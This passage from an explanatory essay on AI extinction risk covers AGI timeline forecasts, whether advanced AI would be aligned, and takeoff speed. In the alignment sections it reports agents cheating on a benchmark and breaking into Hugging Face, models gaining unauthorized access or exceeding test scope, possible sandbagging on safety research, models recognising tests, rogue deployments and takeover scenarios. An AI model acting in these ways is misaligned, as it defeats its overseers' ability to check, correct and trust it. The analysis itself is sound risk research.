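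The wording of the follow-up question makes that reading less certain. The tournament question specified extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up was only about "the probability of human extinction" given AGI, so some people may have included nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, the same as they later gave assuming AGI. Any risk from other causes would also add more to the figures for 2200, which cover another century. If both groups added a similar amount for other causes, their answers would look more alike than their opinions about AI were.

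The samples were small, with 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts, depending on the question. Participants in the follow-up received no reward for accuracy and did not discuss their answers. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some people answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT and others afterwards. A group's median answers to different questions also need not be consistent with each other, as one person's beliefs should be. Even allowing for these problems, the difference between 13% and 20% is too small to account for a ninefold gap.

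### The expert panel in 2026

Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner, according to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists, and it also surveys the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.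 If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which has an estimated 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, so it would be inaccurate to report that experts expect AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065, and the chance passes 50% at around 2057.

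In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 at about 21%. The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply a chance of more than 40% by the same year. The two questions differ, but the forecasts have clearly shifted toward earlier AGI.

Risk estimates have not always risen as forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved earlier. In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, almost the same event as in the XPT. Their median forecast was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). When AGI seemed further away, the XPT's AI experts had put the chance by 2050 at 5%. LEAP's experts come from more fields, so the choice of experts probably matters more here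 than the change in dates.

The ninth wave also tested the effect of speed directly by having respondents estimate the risk in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

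| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid world is five times as risky as the slow world by 2050, and still five times as risky by 2100. If rapid progress only brought the same danger forward, the slow world should largely have caught up by then. Suppose the rapid world reaches AGI in 2030 and the slow world has a 70% chance of reaching it, in 2060. Timing would then make the rapid world about 1.5 times as risky by 2100 if the median delay between AGI and catastrophe is 11 years, and about 2.2 times if it is 85 years. The remaining factor of two or three would have to come from a higher r.

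In their written reasons, both optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. But the rapid-progress scenario also has far more capable AI, including robots, so some of the increase may reflect what AI can do by 2030 rather than lost preparation time. The experts' views on the value of time are also opinions that no one has tested.

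The same wave suggests that if AGI came early, it might arrive before a disaster had warned people of the danger or a government had restricted an AI release. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 and a one in two chance that it comes by 2035, so the overall chance of such a warning is about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The median expert also gave even odds that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

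If AGI arrives in 2050, people will probably have seen at least one serious accident and had years of practice at regulating AI, but if it arrives in 2028, they may well have had neither. Faster progress would presumably bring accidents and regulation forward too, so this contrast is somewhat overstated. The panelists also disagreed about whether a warning would lead to effective protection.

### The case for a much earlier date

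Some forecasters think AGI is a year or two away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best humans without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

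Less than three months earlier, the group member with the shortest timeline had put the chance of the AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Since one uncertain estimate moved the forecast this much, the forecast could move back just as quickly.

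Many people forecast AGI using the time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The tasks are mostly software tasks. In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

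At that pace, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in 22 months, around September 2028. On METR's original trend, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, it would get there in mid-2030, still long before 2050.

LEAP's panelists forecast this measure badly. In April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on May 8, before the survey closed. The experts did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. If the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, it would have needed only about five more months to reach eight hours.

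Not every forecaster was too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model reached around 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours suggests that the forecast was quite good, although METR had changed the tasks since January.

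The length of the horizon is uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error of that size in the horizon matters little for forecasting, because at the current pace the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in just over four months.

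*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem with the trend. Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the past growth less impressive than it looks. The problem matters less for current models, because above 30 minutes the difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

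The most serious objection is that software tests may be a poor guide to how well AI does other work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on code and mathematics by automatically checking the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

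*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The comparison is imperfect because Naam inferred the METR figures from other benchmark scores, and because Anthropic, which has published less data, may be ahead.

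A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If AI's performance on real work stayed that far behind its benchmark scores, it would lag by 18 months at the current pace, which would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to forecast AGI for 2028 or 2050. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. If so, benchmark scores could keep doubling while AI improves much more slowly at the jobs that would count toward AGI.

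### How much is only a matter of definition

The definition of AGI can shift a forecast by decades. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a classic video game. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labor, or to transform the world just as profoundly.

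Small changes in a question's wording can also have large effects on forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled date in mind.

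Definitions explain much less of the difference between LEAP's AGI date of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027. The AI Futures Project's system must beat top experts, while LEAP's only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so on ability alone LEAP's AGI should come first.

LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and affordable, and that most of the panel agree it qualifies, which could delay its date. An AI company might use such a system internally for months before selling it, and skeptical panelists might take a few years to be persuaded. But for both dates to be right, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would have to exist for more than 20 years without meeting these conditions. A ban could cause such a delay, but the AI Futures Project's forecast explicitly leaves out any major slowdown. Without a major slowdown, the two groups must expect very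 different rates of progress, and their disagreement depends mainly on whether AI's gains on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of human work.

Settling that question would still leave much of the disagreement about doom. Judging by LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 10% if convinced that AI would surpass the best humans by 2030. That is slightly below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming that AGI would arrive.

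## Whether advanced AI would be aligned

Two people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 can still disagree sharply about the danger, because one expects it to be aligned and the other does not. The chance of misalignment is the first factor in the conditional risk, r, so it limits how high r can be. Someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 5% cannot put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI above 5%, however easy they think a takeover would be.

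### Strong alignment and good behavior

An AI behaves well under supervision if it does what its developers want while they can check its work, correct it and shut it down. To be strongly aligned, it must keep doing what they want when they can no longer do any of those things. Developers have supervised every AI system so far, at least loosely, so there is evidence about supervised behavior but not about strong alignment, which is what the arguments about extinction concern.

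An AI can behave well without being strongly aligned, just as an employee who plans to rob the company may do excellent work until he is given the keys to the safe. A strongly aligned AI could still cause damage by accident because it misunderstood an instruction.

People who estimate the chance that "AI will be aligned" often don't specify which property they mean, and their estimate can depend heavily on it. Someone could consistently give a 90% chance that the first AGI behaves well for its developers and a 20% chance that the superintelligence after it is strongly aligned. Carlsmith defined his terms more carefully than most. A fully aligned system would not seek power against people's wishes in any situation, while a practically aligned one would not do so in the situations it actually meets. He gave a 40% chance to his third premise, that practical alignment will prove much harder than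 building something that merely looks good enough to deploy.

### Whether something less would be enough

Practical alignment might prevent a catastrophe if people control which situations the AI meets. They could give it narrow tasks, keep it off the internet and have other systems monitor it. The AI's aims might also be too modest to be dangerous, since a system that aims only to finish today's task has little reason to seek lasting control of the world. An AI that took over but cared slightly about humans might let most of them live, as Christiano expected in about half of takeovers, though living under such an AI would hardly be a good outcome.

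Supervision also has to keep working. If misaligned AI has a 2% chance each year of escaping its supervisors for good, the chance that it escapes within 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. At 0.2% a year, it is about 10%. A few years of supervision could be very valuable if researchers use the time to work out strong alignment, but permanent supervision would have to be extraordinarily reliable against AI that keeps getting more capable.

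### The pessimists' argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the best-known case that alignment will fail. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. UnHerd (2025) described MIRI as probably the first organized group that set out to stop AI from destroying the world.

Their argument has four premises. Training selects how an AI behaves, not what it aims at. Many different aims would produce the same good behavior in training. Those aims lead to different behavior once the AI is powerful enough to act on them. The first failure then may be final, because an AI that has taken control will not let anyone retrain it. These premises don't depend on the details of the book's story about how a takeover might go.

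Yudkowsky and Soares also contributed to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter introduction from MIRI. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction," though a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. Because the conclusion is conditional, someone who expects much better methods by the time superintelligence arrives could accept the whole argument and still be hopeful.

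### Training selects behavior

To train a language model, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm feeds it text, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and changes the numbers slightly to make its predictions more accurate. Later the developers give the model tasks and score its attempts, and the algorithm changes the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers never write a goal into the network directly, and no one can reliably identify its goals by examining it after training.

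Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them do so because sweet food was nourishing. But humans ended up wanting the sweetness itself. Once they had the technology, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives, neither of which helps spread their genes.

The comparison may be unfair to developers, who can look ahead and change what they reward. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry defends a more optimistic view of AI evolution that he developed with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. They think AI development is closer to breeding domestic animals than to natural selection, because people choose which systems to keep. An AI that people select for usefulness may not need the drives for survival or dominance that wild animals need.

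But breeders get what they select for, and AI developers select for high scores, which are not quite what they want. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a cybersecurity benchmark. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by mistake. According to Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 of them ended up on a message board that the agents had improvised, and many joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

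OpenAI presumably wanted agents that solve problems, but some of the agents it trained would go to great lengths to get a passing score. This supports the premise that training can produce aims nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that training must do so, because OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks or rewarded agents for reporting them.

### Whether AI wants anything

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields Medal winner, discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky for three hours in January 2025. His main argument was that an AI could have the wrong wants, such as wanting to kill people, only if it could have wants at all, and that it was not clear it could. They recorded the conversation, but it was never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts his old arguments as "layer-1" objections, the kind that occur to people when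 they first think about a subject and that already have well-known answers. He says he is not an expert and is still far too uncertain to push a particular position on the risk.

However, Gowers has clearly changed his mind about whether AI has wants. According to Cheung, he puts the chance at "basically 100%" and defines wanting as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". This definition does not require feelings, and people use the word in the same sense when they say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in. Gowers considers the Hugging Face incident and others like it proof beyond reasonable doubt that AI has wants.

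Cheung writes Gowers's argument as a product:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W),

where W stands for AI having wants, K for those wants including our deaths, and A for AI having the means to bring them about. Alignment belongs in the middle factor, which should also cover an AI that has nothing against people but wants something that their deaths would make easier to get.

Putting the first factor near 100% raises the total less than it might seem, because a weaker definition of wanting makes the middle factor smaller. One person might see a 40% chance that AI will have strong and lasting ambitions, and a 50% chance that such ambitions would be deadly. Another might be certain that AI will have wants of some kind, but see a 20% chance that they would be deadly. Both get 20% before considering whether the AI could succeed.

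Boudry's answer to the question in his title, "nothing much", therefore still has a point if he means strong ambitions. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes the strongest kind of ambition, utility maximization, which means always doing whatever best serves some fixed measure of value. For many such measures, a maximizer has a reason to control almost everything, because any resource might help. An agent that cheats on one test is far from being a utility maximizer. It is unclear how much closer AI will get as developers train it on tasks that last weeks or months, though such agents are worth paying for because they persist over long periods.

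### Many goals fit the same behavior

An AI that answers honestly in every test might value honesty, the approval of whoever reads its answers, or high scores, or it might be avoiding retraining until it can pursue something else. All these aims predict the same test results, so developers can't tell from the results which one the AI has. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training would be very unlikely to produce the intended aim when so many others are possible.

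Counting the aims that fit the training results isn't enough to show that the intended one is unlikely, because training doesn't make them all equally likely. If 1,000 aims fit and all are equally likely, the intended one has a 0.1% chance. If it is 500 times as likely as each of the others, its chance rises to 33%, and if it is 10,000 times as likely, to 91%. The dispute is over how strongly training favors the intended aim.

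The best reason to think advanced AI would be aligned is that language models learn from human writing. By the time developers start training a model to be honest or kind, it has already learned those concepts from billions of pages, and the training only has to connect its behavior to them. AI Impacts makes a similar argument by comparing human values to faces. Nobody could write out complete rules for what a human face looks like, but image generators learned to draw convincing ones from examples. Models may be able to learn human values the same way, even if those values are just as complicated.

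This is a good answer to the older worry that AI would fail to understand what people want, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry about what the AI will care about. An AI could understand honesty without valuing it, as con artists do. A model that has learned what honesty is has probably also learned what pleases a grader, and wherever graders make mistakes, training rewards pleasing them over being honest.

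The face example has a similar weakness. A generator draws typical faces, but a program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest can exploit the detector's errors and produce a pattern nobody would recognize as a face. A powerful AI that optimized hard for an almost correct idea of human welfare could go wrong in the same way. Whether a small error is fatal depends partly on how hard the AI optimizes, which is part of the earlier question about wants. Learning from human text probably improves the odds of alignment considerably, but nobody can measure by how much.

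### What changes when AI becomes powerful

A weak AI with the wrong aim usually does best by behaving well, because otherwise its developers will retrain it. For example, if it aims for high scores, it gets them by doing the work. A far more powerful AI with the same aim might instead take over the computer that records the scores and stop anyone from taking it back.

Even aims that seem compatible can lead to conflict. AI Impacts imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but each also has a reason to seek control of everything, which makes them rivals. An AI and humanity could be in a similar position even if their goals overlap a lot.

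Engineers normally make dangerous technology safe by learning from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will not work for advanced AI, because developers can only practice on AI that is too weak to take over and then have to succeed on AI that is strong enough to. Many people reply that the change will be more gradual. *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk*, a blog post about their book, argues that increasingly independent systems will arrive before superintelligence, so researchers can watch how behavior changes as AI becomes more capable and correct the problems they find.

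However, developers can only correct the faults they see. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and 80 appear in testing but the other 20 appear only when nobody can intervene. If developers fix all 80, the model will behave perfectly in testing but still have 20 faults. Worse, a fix may sometimes teach a model to hide a fault instead of removing it.

Both pessimists and optimists can find support in the incidents of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat, gain internet access and acquire resources. A pessimist can say that this is what the original book would lead us to expect. An optimist can answer that the agents were caught while they were still too weak to do lasting harm, and that developers can now train against this behavior. The optimist's argument depends on future AI continuing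 to make visible mistakes until the faults are gone. That is more plausible if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, because an AI that is almost able to take over might try too early and fail.

### AI help with alignment research

Developers also hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Thousands of copies of a capable model could run experiments around the clock. Even a model that was not strongly aligned could help, as long as it did honest work while people could still check it. If each model helped to build a better aligned successor, alignment could keep pace with capability.

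The plan is weakest where the work is hardest to check. A model can easily check whether its code runs, but recognizing a good idea in alignment takes judgment, and METR found models much worse at tasks that need it. In November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model is just bad at this research, developers can wait for a better one. It would be much more serious if a model held back on purpose, because that could lead researchers to trust a method that doesn't work.

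Anthropic treats that possibility as a route to catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that people would probably limit the harm from "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly less than its best across a great deal of work. The plan could still succeed if researchers find ways to check the results that matter, or if models trustworthy enough to help arrive well before models dangerous enough to make that help necessary.

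### How current models behave

Anthropic's disclosures give some idea of how often models overstep. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the cases. It then widened the search to 481 million and found nothing else as severe.

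The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts is extremely low partly because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 did have internet access, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and some of those actions affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the testers had turned off the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release. The 21% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but a better guide than the transcript rate to what the model will do when nothing stops it.

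*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September, according to Last Week in AI (2026). Neither of the alignment problems Anthropic names amounts to a plan to take over the world, and a model could have both while meaning to do exactly what its user asked. But they do show that the model's developers have not yet reliably achieved even good behavior under supervision.

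Newer models have done better on the UK test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the models are more aware of being tested. The better results would be encouraging if they came from training, but they would be almost no evidence of better alignment if they came from awareness of the test.

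METR has repeatedly reviewed whether misaligned AI is an immediate danger. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe on their own initiative "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) agreed, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that alignment tests may be less informative if models can recognize them. METR's confidence came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident.

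By May, METR had assessed more capable agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have made such a deployment hard to shut down, but METR expected that to become substantially easier for them within months.

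In its August report, Anthropic again argued that the risk was low, this time as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

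The review was fairly light, because METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their verdict is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it gives almost no reassurance about AGI, because it depends on the models' limited capability, which AGI would not share.

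### Why good behavior changes few minds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is aligned. They expect an aligned system to behave well in a test 95% of the time, allowing for accidents, and a misaligned one to behave well 70% of the time, because it has reasons to hide its aims or simply has no occasion to act on them. If the system behaves well, then

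P(aligned | good behavior) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.825 ≈ 58%.

The evidence raises the estimate by only eight percentage points, because both kinds of system usually pass. It also would not bring people who disagree closer together. Someone who started at 5% would move to 7%, and someone at 90% would move to 92%.

Passing many tests would be stronger evidence of alignment if the tests were independent. Ten independent passes would raise the 50% to about 95%. But a misaligned system that passes one test because it recognizes that it is being tested will probably pass the others for the same reason, so ten passes may be little more evidence than one.

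The most important number in the calculation is the 70%. The table shows what happens to the 50% belief if it changes.

| Chance that a misaligned system behaves well | Belief in alignment after good behavior |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 95% | 50% |

Anthropic in effect argues for the top of the table. It first claims in its report that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight on purpose. If that is right, a badly misaligned model would probably have been detected. Anthropic also says it could be wrong if, for instance, models recognize tests more often than it believes or their abilities change suddenly with scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

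Good behavior in tests is strong evidence that a weak model is aligned. As models get better at hiding their aims, the same behavior becomes weak evidence, unless researchers find tests that a capable model cannot recognize or pass by faking.

The conclusion about today's system also has to hold for a far more capable one. Suppose that a superintelligence has a 60% chance of being strongly aligned if today's models are aligned, and a 20% chance if they are not. Raising the probability that today's models are aligned from 50% to 58% then raises the chance of a strongly aligned superintelligence only from 40% to 43%.

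Bad behavior should change minds more. With the same starting numbers, a failed test lowers the chance that a system is aligned from 50% to 14%, because a misaligned system is six times as likely to fail as an aligned one. According to Cotra, the incidents of 2026 and the apparent acceleration of AI progress have led a number of researchers and industry leaders to think that the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing down. Nobody knows the real ratio, however, and an optimist can fairly object that it may be well below six for overstepping in a cybersecurity test, because an aligned but clumsy system might overstep almost as often as a misaligned one.

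### Published estimates

Few people have published a probability that advanced AI would be aligned. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive, which implies a 60% chance that it will not be. His figure concerns AI before 2070 and assumes that his first two premises are true. Bensinger and colleagues think that superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals but give no number. Growiec and Prettner use their values for misaligned goals only as illustrations. Gowers's "basically 100%" is the chance that AI will have wants, whether or not they are dangerous.

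An overall estimate of doom can still limit what a person's estimate of alignment could be. Christiano gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover. If a takeover requires misaligned AI, he must put the chance that some powerful AI is misaligned at 22% or more. Irving gives a 50% chance of doom given superintelligence. If all of that doom comes from misaligned AI, his chance of strong alignment can be at most 50%, though the limit is higher if some of the doom comes from people misusing AI. If misaligned AI also accounts for all of Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom, his chance of strong alignment can be at most 0.01%.

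A low estimate of the chance of catastrophe is much weaker evidence of someone's views on alignment than a high one. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% could mean he is nearly certain that AI will be aligned, or that he thinks misaligned AI is likely but could never take control.

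## How fast AI would improve after AGI

If the first AGI is misaligned, people may still have time to notice and correct it before it becomes too capable to stop. That time depends partly on how long the takeoff to superintelligence lasts. Developers could study many generations of models during a ten-year takeoff, each only somewhat more capable than the last, but they might get only one or two generations during a six-month takeoff.

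Takeoff speed, or how fast AI would improve after AGI, is separate from both when AGI arrives and how long a takeover would last. Someone could expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2060, or AGI in 2060 and superintelligence three months later. An AI that became superintelligent within a year of AGI might still need decades to gain control of the physical world.

AI can speed up AI research well before it can do all of it, so progress can accelerate before AGI. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but criticized the report for missing that a large speed-up could come before full automation and would also be dangerous.

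### AI that does AI research

AI companies make progress partly by buying more chips and partly by finding better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing power. Once AI can do the research, an algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher would let a company run twice as many of them on the same chips to look for further improvements. Some economic models predict that this loop could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

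But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time the cumulative research effort on it doubles. Economists often call this number r, but we already use r for conditional risk, so we call it s.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that research goes twice as fast each time software efficiency doubles. If s is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes four times as much work as the last. The AI researchers are only twice as fast, so it takes them twice as long. If s is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, so it takes them 71% as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/s − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes four months.

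| s | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 5 days | 1.1 years |
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 1.4 months | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 5.7 months | 19 months | 8.2 years |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 171 years | 341 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Someone who thinks s is 1.2 expects that to take about two years, while someone who thinks it is 0.8 expects about eight. The formula cannot hold forever. With an s of 2, as in the top row, infinitely many more doublings would follow within two weeks of the tenth, so progress would have to reach some limit first.

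### The case for a fast takeoff

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that s could well be above one. Researchers can estimate s by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement in algorithms. If effort doubled three times over some period while efficiency doubled four times, s would be 1.33. Eth and Davidson conclude from the historical evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

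In August 2025 Davidson and Houlden published a model of how far such an explosion would go. Its main inputs are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the value of s, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They put s between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Overall, they guessed there was a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

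Three years of progress in one would be a very large change, but it is a more moderate forecast than the word "explosion" suggests. It might not be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence. The range for s also includes values at which progress fades, so the case for a fast takeoff depends on s, which nobody has measured well.

The AI Futures Project expects faster progress. For its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, it estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each stage of AI to the next, then divided by the speed-up from AI. It assumed that algorithmic progress would be 5 times as fast as normal once AI could code better than any human, 25 times as fast once AI was better than any human at all of AI research, and 250 times as fast once it was far better. Research that would take humans 20 years would take just under ten months at 25 times the normal pace and about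 one month at 250 times. The forecast put superintelligence about a year after the first superhuman coder.

The result depends heavily on these speed-ups, which are judgments. At 5 times the normal pace, the same 20 years of research would take 4 years. At the end of 2025 the group moved to a more detailed model that separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Taste matters because an AI with a limited number of chips can still speed up progress by choosing better experiments.

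The group's latest 2026 update also implies a fast takeoff. In many of the futures the group considers likely, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arrives within months of the superhuman AI researcher.

### What could slow it down

Some research work may be hard to automate, which would limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, a project that used to take 100 days takes 55. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 50 days. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined this kind of limit. It is strict only if extra code cannot make up for a shortage of other work.

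By definition, AGI could also choose the experiments and interpret the results, but it would still have to wait for the experiments to run. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a team with faster labor can write and debug its tests in hours instead of days, but still needs cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether its ideas work. On this view, adding AI researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

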